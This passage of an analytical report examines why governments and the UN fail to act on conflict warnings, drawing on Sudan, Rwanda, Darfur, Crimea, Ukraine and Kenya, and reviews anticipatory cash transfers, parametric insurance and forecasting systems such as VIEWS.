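Analysts at ACLED were less worried that El Obeid would fall, but no less worried about its people. They expected no breakthrough in the short term because the RSF had failed to take the city even while completely besieging it between 2023 and early 2025. They predicted that smaller places would change hands and that civilians would suffer from clashes and drone strikes.

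British officials told the International Development Committee on 23 June that they had changed their methods. Will Hines, the FCDO's humanitarian director, said that early warning from the Sudan team had led within days to specific instructions for embassies and to ministers' talks with Egypt and the UAE. Raymond welcomed the strong warnings but said that Britain had still not named the UAE or set out public consequences for the warring parties. Chapman replied that Britain had set out such consequences at the UN the week before. She again preferred to press the UAE privately, and Sarah Champion, the committee's chair, objected that this was the same model as before.

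The ground assault on El Obeid had not come by 23 July. Meanwhile, the RSF attacked about ten villages and towns of the Zaghawa, a non-Arab people, near the border with Chad, and burned several of them, according to ACLED's *Where is Sudan's frontline moving next?* (2026). ACLED had counted 63 deaths in three districts there since June. After El Fasher fell, it had named the Zaghawa as the group the RSF was most likely to target, but the danger to them received far less attention than El Obeid did.

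A few days later the army said it had taken three towns north of El Obeid. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudanese Army, RSF Both Claim Gains in Kordofan as Fighting Continues* (2026) reported that the RSF denied losing them. Eltayeb (2026), a researcher at ACLED, treated the capture as real and said it gave the army a much better supply route to El Obeid. The army then pushed west. By mid-November it had taken Al-Khuway, the first city it captured in West Kordofan during the offensive, according to The Levant Files' *Sudan's army closes on Al-Nuhud as South Sudan delays its vote* (2026). The newsletter Global Rift wrote on 1 December that the army had broken the siege of El Obeid.

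The massacre the UN feared in El Obeid did not happen, but many civilians still died across Sudan. Global Rift cites a UN report that drone strikes killed more than 1,630 civilians between January and October 2026, almost three-quarters of the civilian deaths the UN could verify.

Diplomacy may have contributed to El Obeid's escape. The warnings could have made the RSF or its backers hesitate in June and July, giving the army time to attack. It is at least as likely that the army saved the city by force and would have done so even if the Security Council had said nothing. A record of what foreign governments told the RSF's suppliers, and how the suppliers responded, could help separate the two explanations, but most of those conversations are private.

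Officials responded faster than they had for El Fasher, and the most senior bodies warned earlier and in plainer terms. It is much less clear whether they became more willing to pressure the RSF's suppliers. Because the army succeeded, governments never had to decide what to do if the RSF ignored them, which is where the response to Resolution 2736 had failed.

ACLED's forecast for El Obeid, which proved correct, assumed that a city that had survived one siege would probably survive another. Statistical systems work in much the same way when they project a place's recent past forward. The same rule would have been right about El Fasher every month from mid-2024 to September 2025, and wrong in October, when the city fell.

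## Why do decision-makers not act on warnings they receive?

Officials in London and New York had more than a year of warnings about El Fasher, and the city still fell. A warning can fail in four ways. It may never reach anyone with the power to act on it. It may reach them but not convince them. They may believe it but lack the authority, staff, money or votes to respond. Or they may believe it and have the means to respond, but give something else priority.

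A more accurate forecast helps only when decision-makers disbelieve a warning because they doubt its accuracy. The four failures are hard to tell apart afterwards because the visible result is the same. A government that chose not to act also has a strong incentive to say that it did not know or could not help.

How officials protected their own people is often good evidence of what they believed. The United States moved its embassy out of Kyiv ten days before Russia invaded in 2022, while the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was still in the city when the attack began. The US government evidently believed the warning and the German government did not. In Rwanda, Belgium, France and the United States evacuated their citizens within days of the first killings in April 1994, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain why the Security Council voted on 21 April to shrink the UN force.

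### The cost of believing a warning

George and Holl (1997) argue in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* that how receptive policymakers are to a warning depends on how strong the signal is, whether it fits what they expect, and what they stand to lose by recognising it. Much of the later work on the warning-response gap starts from this paper.

One explanation is that officials who accept a warning have to decide what to do about it, and every option may be bad, so doubting the evidence is easier. On this account, some officials disbelieve warnings because they do not want to act on them.

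George and Holl's example is Korea in 1950. The United States had withdrawn its last combat troops from South Korea in 1949, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence line in the Pacific that excluded it. Reports of a North Korean build-up reached Washington that spring, and in June the CIA estimated that the North was capable of capturing Seoul. Taking these warnings seriously would have forced the Truman administration to reconsider its decision not to defend the South, or to accept in advance that the South might be lost. It had done neither when North Korea invaded on 25 June. Within a week, Truman had reversed the decision and committed ground troops.

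In the Korean case, the warning may simply have been too weak to prompt action. There had been border clashes and rumours of invasion for months, and the CIA estimate described what the North could do, not what it would do or when. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much the consequences of accepting the warning mattered.

George and Holl also describe a conflict over timing. Warners want action early, while there are still many options and most require few resources. Leaders put off hard choices, partly because the evidence will be better later and partly because the problem may go away. Israel faced this dilemma in 1973, before Egypt and Syria attacked in the Yom Kippur War. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) cites research showing that Israeli leaders had received a warning but were reluctant to call up their forces. Mobilising would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged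 Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

The warnings about Ukraine in 2022 are a better test, because several governments received much the same message. Washington could accept it fairly easily, having already ruled out sending troops. Paris and Berlin would have had to admit that years of diplomacy and trade with Moscow had failed. Poland took the warnings seriously. It had more to fear from a Russian invasion than France did, but it also had less policy to revise. Belief in the warnings was thus more closely related to how much policy a government would have to change than to the size of the threat it faced.

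But expectations would explain the same pattern, since the Poles had long expected the worst of Russia. American officials also knew their own sources, while many allies saw only the conclusions. And because almost any warning calls for something awkward, after every failure a historian can find a reason why leaders might not have wanted to believe the warning. The idea that such reasons lead them to dismiss warnings would be easier to test if somebody recorded the reasons before the outcome was known.

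### What psychology explains

Policymakers might also ignore warnings without any motive for doing so. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, looks only at errors that come from how people process information, not at wishful thinking. He concludes that analysts will tend to overestimate risks and that policymakers will tend to resist calls for prevention.

Analysts may overestimate the risk of a coup or war because they remember events that happened more easily than those that might have happened but did not. Describing a possible war in detail also makes it seem more likely. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts, found that scenario exercises could lead them to give probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

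Estimates can also be too low when people start from a figure they know and adjust it too little. Woocher suggests that earlier massacres in Rwanda, which killed a few thousand people, may have kept forecasts too low before 1994.

For a policymaker, prevention means accepting a small, certain loss now to avoid a larger loss that may never come. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds that people facing such a choice often prefer to risk the larger loss. People also respond poorly to scale. In one set of experiments, participants offered as much money to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil as to save 200,000 or two million.

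The theory does not always predict gambling, however. People also give small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy insurance. In a version of the theory that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a loss of x units with probability p feels as bad, up to a constant, as

w(p) × x^0.88

where w(p) is the weight that people give to the probability. With their typical values, w is about 0.454 for a 50 per cent chance and 0.111 for a 5 per cent chance.

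Suppose an official can accept a certain loss of 1 unit to remove a 50 per cent chance of losing 2. Under prospect theory, the certain loss feels like 1 and the risk feels like about 0.8, so the official waits. If the same certain loss would remove a 5 per cent chance of losing 20, the risk feels like about 1.6, so the official acts. The average loss from waiting is 1 unit in both cases. Most warnings of new wars resemble the second case, in which the theory predicts action.

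Prevention is less attractive than insurance because it seldom removes the whole risk. Suppose paying 1 unit only cuts a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 to 4 per cent. Under prospect theory, acting then feels like a loss of 6.5 and waiting like a loss of 6.4, so the two are nearly tied. Officials may also treat a very small risk as zero. The theory therefore gives a good reason to expect inaction when the risk is high, but a much weaker one for the rare outbreaks that early warning systems are meant to catch.

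Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, often with small stakes, and little of it comes from real officials. For evidence about professionals, Woocher relies mainly on Tetlock's work with forecasters and on Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who applied the laboratory findings to intelligence work. Neither Tetlock nor Heuer observed ministers deciding whether to prevent a war. Woocher calls his account "far from definitive", partly because some biases can push in either direction, and he thinks professional analysts are probably less biased than most people.

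The historical cases do not show a general tendency to overestimate. Ikani reports that only 14 per cent of 905 international relations scholars polled just before Russia's 2014 intervention in Crimea thought annexation likely. In 2022 US intelligence overestimated how quickly Kyiv would fall, but French intelligence underestimated the chance of an invasion. The cases fit the prediction about policymakers better, but they also fit George and Holl's explanation, so they cannot show whether a mental shortcut or a political motive was responsible.

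### Were the warnings as clear as they look now?

Both explanations assume that the warnings were good. Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, was puzzled by how often people claim after a disaster that there had been good warnings. He wondered whether leaders could really have ignored all the warnings if there were so many good, timely ones. The university's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes the research project that followed.

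Its main result is *Warning about War* (2019), a book Meyer wrote with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto. The book covers the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It compares the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) across these cases.

In the chapter *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. It succeeds if policymakers pay more attention, change their minds and mobilise for action. A good warning therefore needs several kinds of claim. An analyst might write that fighting will probably spread to a border province within two months (knowledge), that this would drive refugees into an allied country (relevance), and that sending monitors now could prevent it (action). If a report contains only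 the first claim, policymakers have to work out for themselves why it matters and what they could do.

Many reports that later became famous as warnings did not contain a clear claim. The 2019 chapter *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* argues that earlier research counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most analysis of foreign countries was not presented as a warning, and the warnings it did contain were often heavily hedged or buried in routine reporting.

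Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose an official received 500 reports on a country in six months. Twenty contained hints of mass killing, 40 indicated that the peace process was holding, and the rest covered other matters. After a massacre, an inquiry would find the 20 warnings, but they made up only 4 per cent of the reports the official received, and the hopeful reports outnumbered them two to one. Woocher cites evidence that hindsight distorts judgement more when an event happens than when it does not, so a war that a warning helped to avert leaves a weaker impression than one that broke out.

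The strongest challenge to the usual view concerns Rwanda. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019) reports that most of the sources other writers cite contained no warning and were more ambiguous than those writers claim. It distinguishes an indication, such as a delivery of weapons, from a warning, which explains what the indication means. It concludes that communicating the danger was as much of a problem as the will and ability to respond.

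*Preventing the Bloodbath* argues instead that the intelligence was convincing and that UN headquarters held back because it knew the major powers, especially the United States, were not committed.

Dallaire's cable of January 1994 supports the second view better than most documents in the Rwandan files. It contained all three kinds of claim, and officials in New York probably would not have told him to brief three ambassadors if they had thought the information worthless. But the cable relied on one informant whom Dallaire did not fully trust.

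Unclear warnings can help to explain the UN's response in Rwanda in January 1994, but not in late April, when people were killing Tutsi in the open. A clearer cable in January might have changed that month's decision, but not necessarily how much Rwanda mattered to the members of the Security Council.

### Why some warners are believed

If warning is persuasion, it matters who is speaking. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, lists what the most effective warners had in common:

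- earlier personal contact with the decision-makers, which had created some trust
- a good reputation and a record of sound analysis and warnings
- an understanding of the decision-makers' agendas and sensitivities
- broadly the same political outlook
- a willingness to take professional risks

Decision-makers have reasons to judge a warning by who gives it. Ministers, unlike experts, hear warnings constantly, usually with a request for money attached, and they learn to look for what the person giving each one stands to gain. They also cannot check most of the evidence themselves, so when a warning comes from a stranger, they may struggle to tell whether it is correct.

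The EU's response to Russia in 2013–2014 is an example of decision-makers not acting on warnings. In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an association agreement with the EU. In January and February 2014 the EU consulate in Crimea reported troop movements there. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, also warned their colleagues directly, and Sikorski later said they had been "literally begging".

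Sikorski and Bildt had access, rank and knowledge of the region, but they did not share the outlook of many of their colleagues, who saw them as hawks on Russia. Ikani reports that other officials dismissed their warnings as paranoid or politically motivated. Repeated warnings had also lost their effect. A shared outlook, the fourth trait on Meyer's list, helps a warner to be heard, but a minister who trusts only people with a similar outlook will miss warnings that contradict it, which makes the government easier to surprise.

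Decision-makers can doubt a well-supported warning because of the warner's record. The French and German governments doubted the American warnings of 2022 partly because of Iraq, and Ikani also points to the US failure to foresee how quickly Kabul would fall in 2021. Over Iraq, the US had acted too readily on a threat. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, argues that US politicians selected and distorted intelligence about Iraqi weapons to justify a war they already wanted. Greater receptivity to warnings would not have helped in that case, and the damage to American credibility lasted almost twenty years.

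Better persuasion has limited effect because analysts can do little about most of the factors that influence whether a warning persuades. *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* lists six main ones. Two concern the warners, inside and outside government. The other four are how hard the case is to diagnose, how much is politically at stake in the country concerned, how many other issues compete for attention, and what policy the government already favours.

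### Warnings that get stuck

Some warnings never reach a decision-maker. In 2015 the FBI learned that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into the computers of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. As Ikani recounts, an agent called the committee's switchboard and asked for the cybersecurity team. The committee had none, so the operator transferred him to the help desk. The employee who later took his call doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote an unalarming memo. The committee did not fully cooperate until June 2016, about nine months after the first call, and WikiLeaks published thousands of its emails the following month.

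The intelligence in that case was correct, but communication failed between the people who had it and the people who could act on it. Secrecy made this worse, because agencies that wanted to keep their evidence classified were reluctant to speak publicly about the hack.

Ryan Grist, a former senior official at the OSCE's mission in Georgia, told the BBC that he had warned of Georgian military activity before the August 2008 war with Russia and that his superiors had failed to pass his reports on. The OSCE rejected the accusation. Diplomats from many countries were already watching the region closely, so even if Grist was right, his reports would have added detail about a danger that governments knew of.

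A warning can also reach the wrong department. The European Commission's trade department led the negotiations on the EU's agreement with Ukraine and treated it largely as a technical matter. Meyer argues that closer coordination with the EU's diplomatic service, and with member states that knew Russia well, would have revealed the security risks. He found similar isolation between departments in most of the six crises he compared, which included the financial crisis of 2008 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

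Meyer chose cases already prominent in the media as possible fiascos, and he describes his findings as preliminary. Governments that handled a threat well may have been just as divided into departments. Without such cases for comparison, nobody can say how much of the failure the divisions caused.

### Able to act, but only together

Even when a warning reaches the right office, its staff may be too stretched to use it, as Britain's Sudan team was in 2024. Monnier and colleagues point out that early warning systems are seldom connected to measures to prevent conflict. An official who accepts a warning may therefore still have no plans to choose from.

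Regional organisations often have to warn about their own member governments, which makes it harder for them to act. Herbert Wulf and Tobias Debiel compared the African Union, ECOWAS, IGAD and two organisations in Asia and the Pacific in their 2009 working paper, *Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanisms*. They attribute the weak link between warning and response partly to shortages of staff and money, and partly to member states that resist outside involvement to protect their sovereignty. As a compromise, IGAD's system began by monitoring cattle raids and other clashes between herders near borders, which governments found less threatening than reports on their own conduct.

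Violence broke out in Burundi in 2015 after President Pierre Nkurunziza decided to seek a third term. That December the African Union's Peace and Security Council, which had received warnings, authorised 5,000 troops to protect civilians, but Burundi's government refused to admit them. The Union's founding treaty allows it to intervene without consent in cases such as genocide, but its heads of state decided against doing so a month later. The mass killing that many feared did not follow, so not sending the troops may have led to fewer deaths than it could have.

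The UN Security Council has the same difficulty built into its rules, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. Russia could therefore have vetoed any mandate to stop its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, whatever warning the other 14 members received.

Whether a failure to act on a warning counts as inability depends on the decision-maker. When Russia vetoed a draft UN Security Council resolution on Sudan in 2024, the Council as a whole could not act, Britain could not make it act, and Russia did not want it to. Blaming "the international community" hides these differences.

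### When something else matters more

Darfur in 2004 is a clear case of a government that believed a warning and still did little more than before. Mukesh Kapila, then the UN's most senior official in Sudan, described the violence on BBC Radio 4, and Meyer cites him as someone who risked his career to be heard. In September, Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate that the killings in Darfur were genocide. He added that this finding required no new action by the United States, which was already pressing Sudan's government and sending aid.

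Washington and London were also helping to negotiate an end to the much longer war between northern and southern Sudan, and many diplomats feared that pressure over Darfur would wreck the talks. The two sides signed a peace agreement in January 2005, but many thousands of people in Darfur died in the meantime. Diplomats who had put the talks first could therefore say that they had weighed one war against another, which is a more serious reason for inaction than indifference.

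Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus resisted warnings about Crimea, which Ikani attributes to their strong ties with Russia, particularly its energy sector. Britain's ties with the UAE may have similarly affected its response to warnings about El Fasher.

A refusal to act can be a reasonable decision. Ikani considers a warning politically successful if decision-makers take it seriously and judge it on its substance, even if they reject it. She counts the US warnings of 2022 as a success within the Biden administration, although Russia still invaded Ukraine. By this standard, the warnings about Darfur also largely succeeded in Washington. The standard is sensible for judging an intelligence service but low for a system meant to prevent violence.

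The table gives the most likely main failure in each case. More than one usually contributed.

| Case | Main failure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, January 1994 | Unable or unwilling to act, with some disbelief | UN headquarters refused the raid but told Dallaire to brief ambassadors |
| Rwanda, April 1994 | Unwilling | States evacuated their own citizens, and the Security Council then cut the UN force |
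| Darfur, 2004 | Unwilling to do more | Powell called the killings genocide but announced no new action |
| Georgia, 2008 | Possibly not heard | Grist's account, which the OSCE rejected |
| Crimea, 2014 | Not believed | Colleagues dismissed Sikorski and Bildt as hawks |
| Ukraine, 2022 (France and Germany) | Not believed | Both governments doubted a full invasion until it began |
| El Fasher, 2025 (Britain) | Partly unable, partly unwilling | The Foreign Office passed over options that needed no Security Council vote |

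Disbelief was the main problem in only two of the seven cases, Crimea and Ukraine. In both, a government planned an attack in secret, which is the kind of war that statistical models forecast worst. In most of the others, the people in charge knew the danger was serious, so a more accurate forecast would probably have changed little.

These are famous disasters, however, and they don't represent warnings in general. When a desk officer ignores a 5 per cent risk in a quiet country, no inquiry follows, whether or not violence does. Disbelief and inattention may well be more common in such cases, which would make better forecasts more useful, but hardly anyone has studied those decisions.

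Inability and unwillingness are the hardest explanations to separate, because governments decide how much capacity they have. Britain's Sudan team was short of staff in 2024, but the government found more people after ICAI criticised it. The team's officials could not have done more with the staff they had, but their superiors could have added staff earlier.

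## What has made warnings lead to action?

The best evidence comes from floods and droughts, where aid agencies decide what to do before a warning arrives, an approach they call anticipatory action. They write a plan, set money aside and agree on a trigger, which is a threshold that releases money or action when a forecast crosses it. Nobody has to persuade a sceptical minister or find funds after the warning.

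### From forecast to payment

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe a UN pilot along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. It had four steps:

1. Two flood models, one European and one run by Bangladesh's government, predicted the flow of water past a single measuring station.
2. On 4 July, the models gave a more than 50 per cent chance that the flow would exceed a level reached about once in five years. This first trigger started the preparations. On 11 July, the five-day forecast put the water 0.85 m above the official danger level, and this second trigger released the money.
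3. The World Food Programme (WFP) followed a plan that already set out who would receive what. It phoned people on existing lists of poor households to check their details and reached 38,000 of 40,000.
4. WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food, to the phones of 23,434 households. More than half got it on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak.

The money came from a UN emergency fund that had agreed to the rules in advance. In the previous year's flood, cash from the same fund reached people 100 days after the peak.

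### What early money achieves

Households that received the money did better than similar ones that did not. Three months later, their children were 5 per cent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and the adults rated their lives 18.7 per cent higher. The comparison households were on the same lists but had no working account with bKash, the only mobile-payment company WFP had hired. They may have differed in other ways, and the researchers had no data on income or wealth to check. The study also compared money with no money, so its results cannot show how much of the gain came from acting early.

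In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of payment timing. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to get the same sum of money either close to the flood's peak or at least a month later. Before the second group got its money, the early group scored 1.1 points (2.4 per cent) higher on an index of food consumption. Its depression scores were 0.10 standard deviations lower and its life satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher. Once both groups had the money, they did equally well.

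The trial provides less evidence about forecasting than about the speed of payment. In Nepal, the early payments began two days after the flood peaked. Floods came in both countries, and the researchers had chosen the recipients beforehand, so the trial could not measure the cost of paying the wrong people after a bad forecast.

Droughts develop over months, which leaves more time to act after a trigger is reached. Niger's government starts payments when a satellite-based index of water for crops falls 10 per cent below its long-term median, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. Aid then arrives three to five months earlier than usual. *The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025), which reports a randomised trial in Niger, found that large early payments helped more than the usual aid before and during the lean season, when food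 runs short before the harvest, but that the difference disappeared afterwards. Another study in Niger, described by Concern Worldwide, found a temporary gain in food security but no evidence that starting payments two months earlier reduced acute malnutrition in young children.

Early cash can also help households in a country at war. Niazi, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anticipatory Cash Transfers Help?*, followed 1,635 households in Baidoa, a district of Somalia, after drought warnings triggered cash payments there. The gains in food consumption faded, but recipients were less likely to move away, by 5 percentage points in the first follow-up survey and 12 in the second. The payments had no significant effect on livestock deaths. The researchers did not assign the money at random, so some of the difference may come from who received it.

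In 2025, agencies activated such plans 146 times in 54 countries and released almost $120 million for 9.6 million people, or about $12.50 each, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026). That is only about 1 per cent of humanitarian spending, according to Humphrey and Kurtz's *Beyond 'Does it work?'*. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that acting early returns about 7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for a rapid response after a disaster starts, according to *FSFC*, an article by its chief economist, Torero Cullen.

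Humphrey and Kurtz ask how often a plan has to activate to cover the full cost of keeping it ready. If a system costs $300,000 a year and each early payment does $1 million more good than a late one, covering a flood that comes once in five years brings an average benefit of $200,000 a year, which is less than the system costs. Covering a flood that comes every two years would bring $500,000 a year, which is more than the system costs.

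### Why conflict is harder

Only a small fraction of the 262 anticipatory action plans active in 2025 concerned conflict and violence, according to the Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*. ReliefWeb reports that anticipatory action mainly covers shocks such as floods, droughts and disease outbreaks, although almost 40 per cent of activations in 2024 took place in fragile and conflict-affected countries. The danger of working in war zones therefore does not explain why so few plans address conflict.

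The UN humanitarian office's Centre for Humanitarian Data reviewed conflict models to see whether they could be used to release money in the same way. Its report, *Assessing the Technical Feasibility of Conflict Prediction for Anticipatory Action*, advises against relying on them alone, because they have a poor record on new wars and the link between a predicted conflict and the resulting humanitarian need is unclear.

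The Bangladesh trigger required a probability above 50 per cent, which no model gives for a war in a country that has long been at peace. A threshold of 5 per cent would release money, but even with a well-calibrated model, no war would follow about 19 of every 20 payments made at that level of risk. Cash still does poor families some good when no war comes, but a donor who expected to pay for war relief may not renew the grant.

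The parties to a conflict, unlike rivers, can react to a forecast. If an armed group knows that a higher forecast will bring cash into a district, it can tax the recipients, block the payments or stage attacks to trigger them. Governments also have reason to object, because a conflict warning, unlike a flood warning, may name them as responsible. This is a problem for an agency that needs the government's permission to work in the country. The same sensitivity led IGAD to start with warnings about cattle raids.

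Some agencies avoid part of the problem by forecasting displacement instead of fighting. The Danish Refugee Council uses two triggers. First, a machine-learning model forecasts an unusually large rise in displacement in particular districts. Then people in those districts report signs that often come before violence, such as closed markets, restrictions on movement or more activity by armed groups.

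An invented example shows why a second trigger helps. Suppose the model picks 100 districts and large displacement follows in 10 of them. Local people report warning signs in 6 of those 10 and in 9 of the other 90. If the agency acts only where both triggers agree, it acts in 15 districts and is right in 6, so its precision rises from 10 to 40 per cent, but it misses 4 of the 10 real cases. Somebody also has to judge the local reports, which brings back some of the discretion that triggers are supposed to remove.

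Donors, aid workers and refugee-led organisations who met in Nairobi in May 2026 agreed that the obstacle to acting before displacement is institutional rather than technical. That is plausible where people have fled similar violence for decades, but not for a first outbreak, which models forecast poorly. *Anticipating Conflict*, the Start Network's review of alerts about displacement and election violence, calls the evidence for forecasting and responding to conflict "nascent". The network, a group of aid organisations, is now developing pilots in Somalia and South Sudan.

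### Insurance that pays out before a war

The FAO wants to insure countries against food crises, including those caused by war. Its facility, Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crises, would use parametric insurance, which pays when an agreed measurement crosses a threshold, without a damage assessment. In Torero Cullen's example, Haiti would receive money when a cyclone of category 3 or higher affects more than 500,000 people. At least six storms between 1963 and 2016 would have qualified, or about one every nine years.

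The facility would use cash for events that happen this often and buy reinsurance for those that happen less than once in 25 years. Torero Cullen writes that $53 million could mobilise up to $745 million of reinsurance at a premium of 7.11 per cent. The $53 million is the premium itself (7.11 per cent of $745 million), so it is spent even if no disaster happens. If the premium is annual, as is usual, the cover costs at least 1.8 times its expected payout, because an event that happens less than once in 25 years has at most a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year.

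VIEWS is working on the conflict part under a contract with the FAO, which was extended by 12 months in July 2025. The contract covers the first stages of a conflict index for the facility, and the addition of VIEWS forecasts to a public risk dashboard and to a situation room that monitors threats to food supplies. In April 2026, according to VIEWS, von der Maase presented preliminary research in Rome on turning conflict forecasts into triggers for parametric insurance. G7 leaders backed the facility in 2024, but PRIO reported in February 2026 that the financing mechanism had not launched and that PRIO's own part was still in research and development.

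Pricing such insurance will be difficult. Insurers estimate how often an event happens from long records, but the risk of conflict is far higher just after fighting stops than after ten years of peace. If governments buy cover only when they expect conflict, an insurer that charges a price based on the long-run average risk will lose money.

The insurer and the FAO also have to choose whether to base payouts on recorded deaths or on a forecast. Recorded deaths are easier to check, but they rise only after violence has begun, and UCDP often revises its provisional counts. A forecast could release money earlier, though perhaps not by much, since VIEWS's forecasts mostly follow recent deaths. Forecasts can also change when the model is updated. VIEWS's forecast for Sudan more than doubled in the month that it released a new model, so a contract tied to the forecast could have paid out partly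 because of a software change. Using the same version of the model throughout the contract would prevent that, but the model would become dated.

### Do numbers help officials decide?

Most warnings to governments describe the risk in words, not numbers. On the standard scale used by US intelligence analysts, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5 to 20 per cent. In the earlier example, the threshold for acting was 5 or 20 per cent, depending on how well prevention works. An official who reads "very unlikely" therefore cannot tell whether the risk exceeds a threshold between those two figures.

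In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test the common objection that numbers mislead people by looking more precise than the evidence behind them. Participants who responded to numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information.

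Whether caution and a wish for more information help prevention depends on the action. Numbers might have made officials even less likely to approve Dallaire's proposed raid on the weapons store in Kigali, which was risky. Sending a mediator is much less risky, so the same caution might not make officials less likely to approve it. A wish for more information could lead an official to send monitors, or to wait.

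Friedman and colleagues found that when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, particularly those who were worst at the task. Training may reduce the problem. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. It is unclear whether the effect would last until a real crisis months later, and most national security agencies do not systematically collect the data needed to find out.

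In experiments published in 2023, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed study results to policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers. Participants changed their minds more when a programme had worked better than they expected than when it had worked worse, and they gave too little weight to the uncertainty of the results. Officials might underreact in the same way to conflict forecasts, which are usually bad news and highly uncertain, but the experiments were about development programmes.

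Information alone can sometimes change what governments do. In a study published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But the letters were cheap and proven, and a mayor could send them without asking anyone else. Few measures to prevent a war have all these advantages.

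### Forecasts inside governments and the UN

US intelligence agencies have had access to prediction markets and prediction polls but have made little use of them. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of about 7 per cent. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and the organiser combines them. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that both methods often do better than traditional intelligence analysis. They interviewed national security professionals to find out why the agencies had not made either method a regular part of their reporting.

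Samotin and colleagues identified three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and limited knowledge of the platforms. Interviews cannot show how much each barrier mattered, and people may be reluctant to admit that they saw a new method as a threat to their jobs. Still, the case is good evidence that making a forecast more accurate is not enough to get it used.

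The public record of how the UN uses VIEWS mostly concerns training and research. VIEWS has run workshops on AI-based early warning for staff of the UN envoy for Yemen, one of them for about a dozen people. In October 2025 it presented its work in a UN webinar. More than 9,000 UN staff received the invitation, and close to 100 people took part. The UN humanitarian office is discussing a pilot that would add VIEWS forecasts to an alert service, but the pilot still needs funding.

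PRIO gave itself five out of five for strengthening its partners' early warning and early action, on the grounds that VIEWS is the leading public system and free to use. This shows that partners can get the forecasts, but not that they act on them. When its funder asked whether VIEWS had helped aid arrive faster, PRIO chose three out of five because it seldom learns how organisations use the forecasts.

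Governments are even less open about how they use forecasts. VIEWS ran its 2023/24 forecasting contest with the German Foreign Office and is a technical partner in a Canadian military contest with ten teams. Both contests helped researchers compare methods, but PRIO says that neither involved operational use of VIEWS forecasts. The German Foreign Office does not seem to have published any example of a decision that changed because of its own platform, PREVIEW.

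Monnier and colleagues propose using triggers in political decisions too, with clear thresholds for action and procedures agreed between agencies. No government would let a model decide whether to send troops, but it could require a named minister to choose from a list of options and record the reason whenever a forecast passes a set level. In Britain, such a record would have settled the dispute over whether ministers saw the 2024 options for protecting civilians in Sudan.

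People who build and use these systems discussed the same problem at the Data for Peace conference in Stockholm in June 2026. *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, published by the Center on International Cooperation that September, first considers data, AI and models and whether the field is closing the gap between warning and action. Branka Panic and her two co-authors then discuss what trust, accountability and political will warnings need, and whom the systems serve and belong to. They call these the harder questions. One co-author works for VIEWS, a forecasting team that might be expected to put better forecasts first, so their judgement carries some weight.

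### Did early warning keep Kenya's 2013 election peaceful?

Practitioners often cite Kenya as a success. After the disputed election of December 2007, violence killed more than 1,100 people and drove up to 600,000 from their homes. The general election of March 2013 was also close, and the loser, Raila Odinga, challenged the result in court, but there was no large-scale violence.

In 2010, Kenyan state bodies, local peace groups and the UN Development Programme launched the Uwiano Platform for Peace, a warning system that let anyone report threats by text message. Staff passed the reports to the police or to local peace committees, whose members could visit the people involved and calm a dispute. Unlike most international systems, Uwiano connected warnings to people nearby who could respond within hours.

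Other changes could explain the peace in 2013. Much of the worst violence in 2008 was between Kalenjin and Kikuyu communities in the Rift Valley. In 2013 their leading politicians, William Ruto and Uhuru Kenyatta, ran together, and both faced charges at the International Criminal Court over the earlier violence. A new constitution had created a Supreme Court whose ruling on the result Odinga was willing to accept. Kenya also deployed tens of thousands of police.

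Earlier and later elections support the political explanation. Serious violence accompanied the elections of 1992 and 1997 but not the one in 2002, when Kenya had no Uwiano and both main candidates were Kikuyu. In 2017, Kenya still had its peace committees, but dozens of people died after the vote, many of them killed by police. A text line can help stop fights between neighbours, but it does little to prevent police from shooting protesters.

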